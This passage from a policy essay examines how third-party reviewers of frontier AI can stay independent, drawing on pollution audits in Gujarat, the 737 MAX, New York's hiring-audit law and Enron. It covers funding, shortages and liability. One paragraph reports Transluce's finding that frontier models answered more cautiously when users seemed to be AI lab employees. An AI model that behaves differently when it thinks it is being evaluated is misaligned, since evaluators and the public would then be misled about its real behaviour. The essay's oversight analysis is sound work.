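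Central payment would carry over most easily because it works with any number of companies. Random assignment would be less effective. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only two or three organisations may be able to assess a particular danger from a frontier model, and a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment would still prevent the developer from dismissing a critic. Reviewers may need months to learn how a company works, so assignments should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex settings. They also note that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but that recent US history shows it is not enough without oversight.

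Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI review. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument. A second AI reviewer can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but METR's main disputes with Anthropic were about whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which no instrument can settle. An accuracy bonus has the same problem, because someone has to know the right answer to award it. An oversight body could give reviewers a model with a planted flaw and record who finds it, but a reviewer who is good at finding planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

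Reviewers of frontier AI also depend on developers for future access, and paying reviewers from a central fund would not change that. METR softened parts of its four-company report partly to preserve its relationships, so independent payment would need to come with a legal right of access. Somebody also has to act on the findings. Gujarat's new system raised *d*, the chance of detecting a problem, but *s*, the chance that detection changed anything, depended on whether the regulator was willing to close plants.

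### The 737 MAX and New York's hiring law

The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, so the people checking the aircraft worked for the company that wanted to sell it. The regulator could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for information about the danger. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude from aviation that overseers without their own technical expertise can become "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee.

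The case is strong evidence against relying on a developer's internal team, even when a regulator oversees that team. It is weaker evidence about outside reviewers, because the checkers were insiders and an independent firm might also have missed the flaw. Two crashes are also not enough to show how often delegation fails, which would require a comparison with other aircraft, like the one between plants in Gujarat.

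Since July 2023, employers in New York City may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

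The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the responsible agency as better funded and generally more aggressive under a new commissioner.

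New York's experience shows how weak a duty becomes when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. It does not show that the auditors were lenient. We also can't tell from the small number of audits how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used tools the law covered. The problem also arose in Gujarat, where roughly three plants in ten filed no audit report in each year of the experiment. The new system made no clear difference to that share.

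The Illinois law avoids much of this problem by using fixed thresholds for revenue and computing power. The problem remains under OpenAI's policy, because the company seeks outside tests only when it decides a release warrants them.

### Too few reviewers and too few clients

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised organisations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute over 100 technical staff. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market in Britain alone, but a firm that can check a bank's credit model may not know how to test a frontier model for scheming.

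A rough calculation shows the scale of the shortage. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about six person-months to answer one question. Suppose a full review of a model covers ten questions of similar difficulty, and eight developers each release three major models a year. The reviews would take

8 × 3 × 10 × 6 = 1,440 person-months a year,

or 120 people working full time. A few hundred people could manage that, but they would have much less time for research, and an expert on biological weapons cannot stand in for one on hacking. In Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues want to train academics to fill the gap. They also warn that compulsory audits could encourage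 firms to churn out poor ones.

The shortage of clients also makes it harder for reviewers to stay independent. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same fees needs at least ten to keep each within the 10% limit, but the Carnegie Endowment counted only five to ten US companies that produce the most sophisticated AI systems. A specialist reviewer would therefore struggle to meet the rule unless it took on other work, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest. Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

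Philanthropists and AI companies now provide most of the money for frontier reviews. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the reviewers and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several. But the plan would start through the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, and a company that disliked a report could stop contributing unless the fund were financed by a compulsory levy.

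AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk, so they would have a good reason to hire strict reviewers. However, Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

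### When reviewers and developers share staff

Independent funding does not help much if a reviewer hopes to work for the developer next year. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of an AI company may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, but long periods would exclude many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor.

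Reviewers who work inside a company may grow too close to it even without changing jobs. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worried that staff would become the auditors' friends. But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them at a distance would limit what they learn. As a compromise, embedded evaluators could gather the evidence and colleagues who have never worked at the company could write the conclusions.

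### Lawsuits against reviewers and shields for developers

A developer might sue a reviewer over a critical report that damaged sales, and people harmed by a system might sue the reviewer that approved it. If a reviewer charging $500,000 faced even a 0.1% chance of having to pay $1 billion, its expected loss would be $1 million, twice its fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that reviewers may therefore turn down the most dangerous systems, where their work would be most useful.

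One proposal is to protect reviewers who act in good faith and follow established practice, without leaving a gap where neither the developer nor the reviewer is liable. A law could cap the damages a careful reviewer owes but leave a dishonest or reckless one fully liable. The cap should be high enough that careless work still costs the reviewer money.

Shielding the developer is much riskier. According to AI Frontiers, a proposed version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. That version failed, though a different version of the bill became law. Connecticut has gone further with a pilot programme that may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely.

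Supporters say that liability shields make the law more predictable and give developers a reason to accept review. But shields also make a lenient reviewer more valuable to developers. A developer with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected liability of $20 million. A certificate that removed all of it would be worth 50 times the $400,000 review fee used earlier, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for the reviewer most likely to grant one.

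Brundage and colleagues think the case for a liability shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that the best safeguards could not have prevented. They say a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. A court could instead treat a good review as evidence that the developer took care, and let the other side challenge that evidence.

### When a narrow audit passes for general approval

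An accurate audit can still mislead people who don't know what it left out. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. In New York, an employer could advertise that its hiring tool had passed a bias audit even if the auditor had only calculated ratios by race and gender. Those ratios would not show whether the tool chose good workers or treated older applicants fairly. The New York law doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

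This false assurance can make people less safe than having no audit. Suppose the hospital prescribing system has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a narrow audit would catch 15% of such flaws. A clean report lowers the chance to about 1.7%. If the hospital then skips its own trial, which would have caught 20% of such flaws, the chance stays at 1.7%. If it had run the trial without the audit, a clean result would have lowered the chance to about 1.6%.

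Publishing a review's scope helps if the exclusions appear next to the conclusion, as in "Independently reviewed for adult patients; not tested on children." Readers can easily miss an exclusion on page 40. Publishing the scope also doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently during a review. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that frontier models gave somewhat more cautious answers when users appeared to be employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using a lab employee's account could see more cautious answers than the public does.

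*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital-rights group CDT, warns that badly designed review could protect AI companies more than people. Financial auditing has long had a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between people who think an audit rules out fraud and auditors who promise only reasonable assurance.

### Remedies and who benefits from them

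Many people who argue for stricter auditing would profit from it, including Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) criticise the limits of New York's law while presenting their company's software for complying with it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work or influence if governments adopted the paper's proposals. Their arguments may still be right, and developers have an interest in weak rules. But strict entry requirements can protect established firms from cheaper competitors, so lawmakers should ask for evidence that a requirement makes reviews more accurate.

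| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, as in California | Can keep out unqualified firms | Developers can still choose the most lenient registered firm |
| Random assignment | Developers can't choose or dismiss their reviewers | There are few reviewers to draw from, and each has to learn how the company works |
| Pooled fees | Reviewers don't depend on one developer for payment | Developers can still withhold access |
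| Published scope | Readers can see what the audit left out | Many people read only the headline |
| Audits of auditors | Someone can catch careless or biased work | The inspectors come from the same small pool of experts |
| Government reviewers | They have no commercial ties and can have legal powers | Governments pay less than AI companies, and politicians may interfere |

After Enron collapsed, the United States set up a body to audit financial auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about lax work and box-ticking, so oversight has exposed these problems but not ended them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could test an audit by giving a second team the same access and comparing the conclusions. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors they did not compete with, and universities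 might do the same for AI if their researchers had no ties to the developers.

Government reviewers need enough money to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget of $15 million. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund private assessors and consider building up their own capacity to evaluate models.

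For frontier models, the most promising arrangement would be to pay reviewers from a compulsory levy. A public body would assign them for several years, guarantee their access and have other reviewers repeat a sample of their work. Nobody has tried this in AI. Governments could start with one part of each review, such as tests of hacking ability, which a second team can rerun on the same version of a model.
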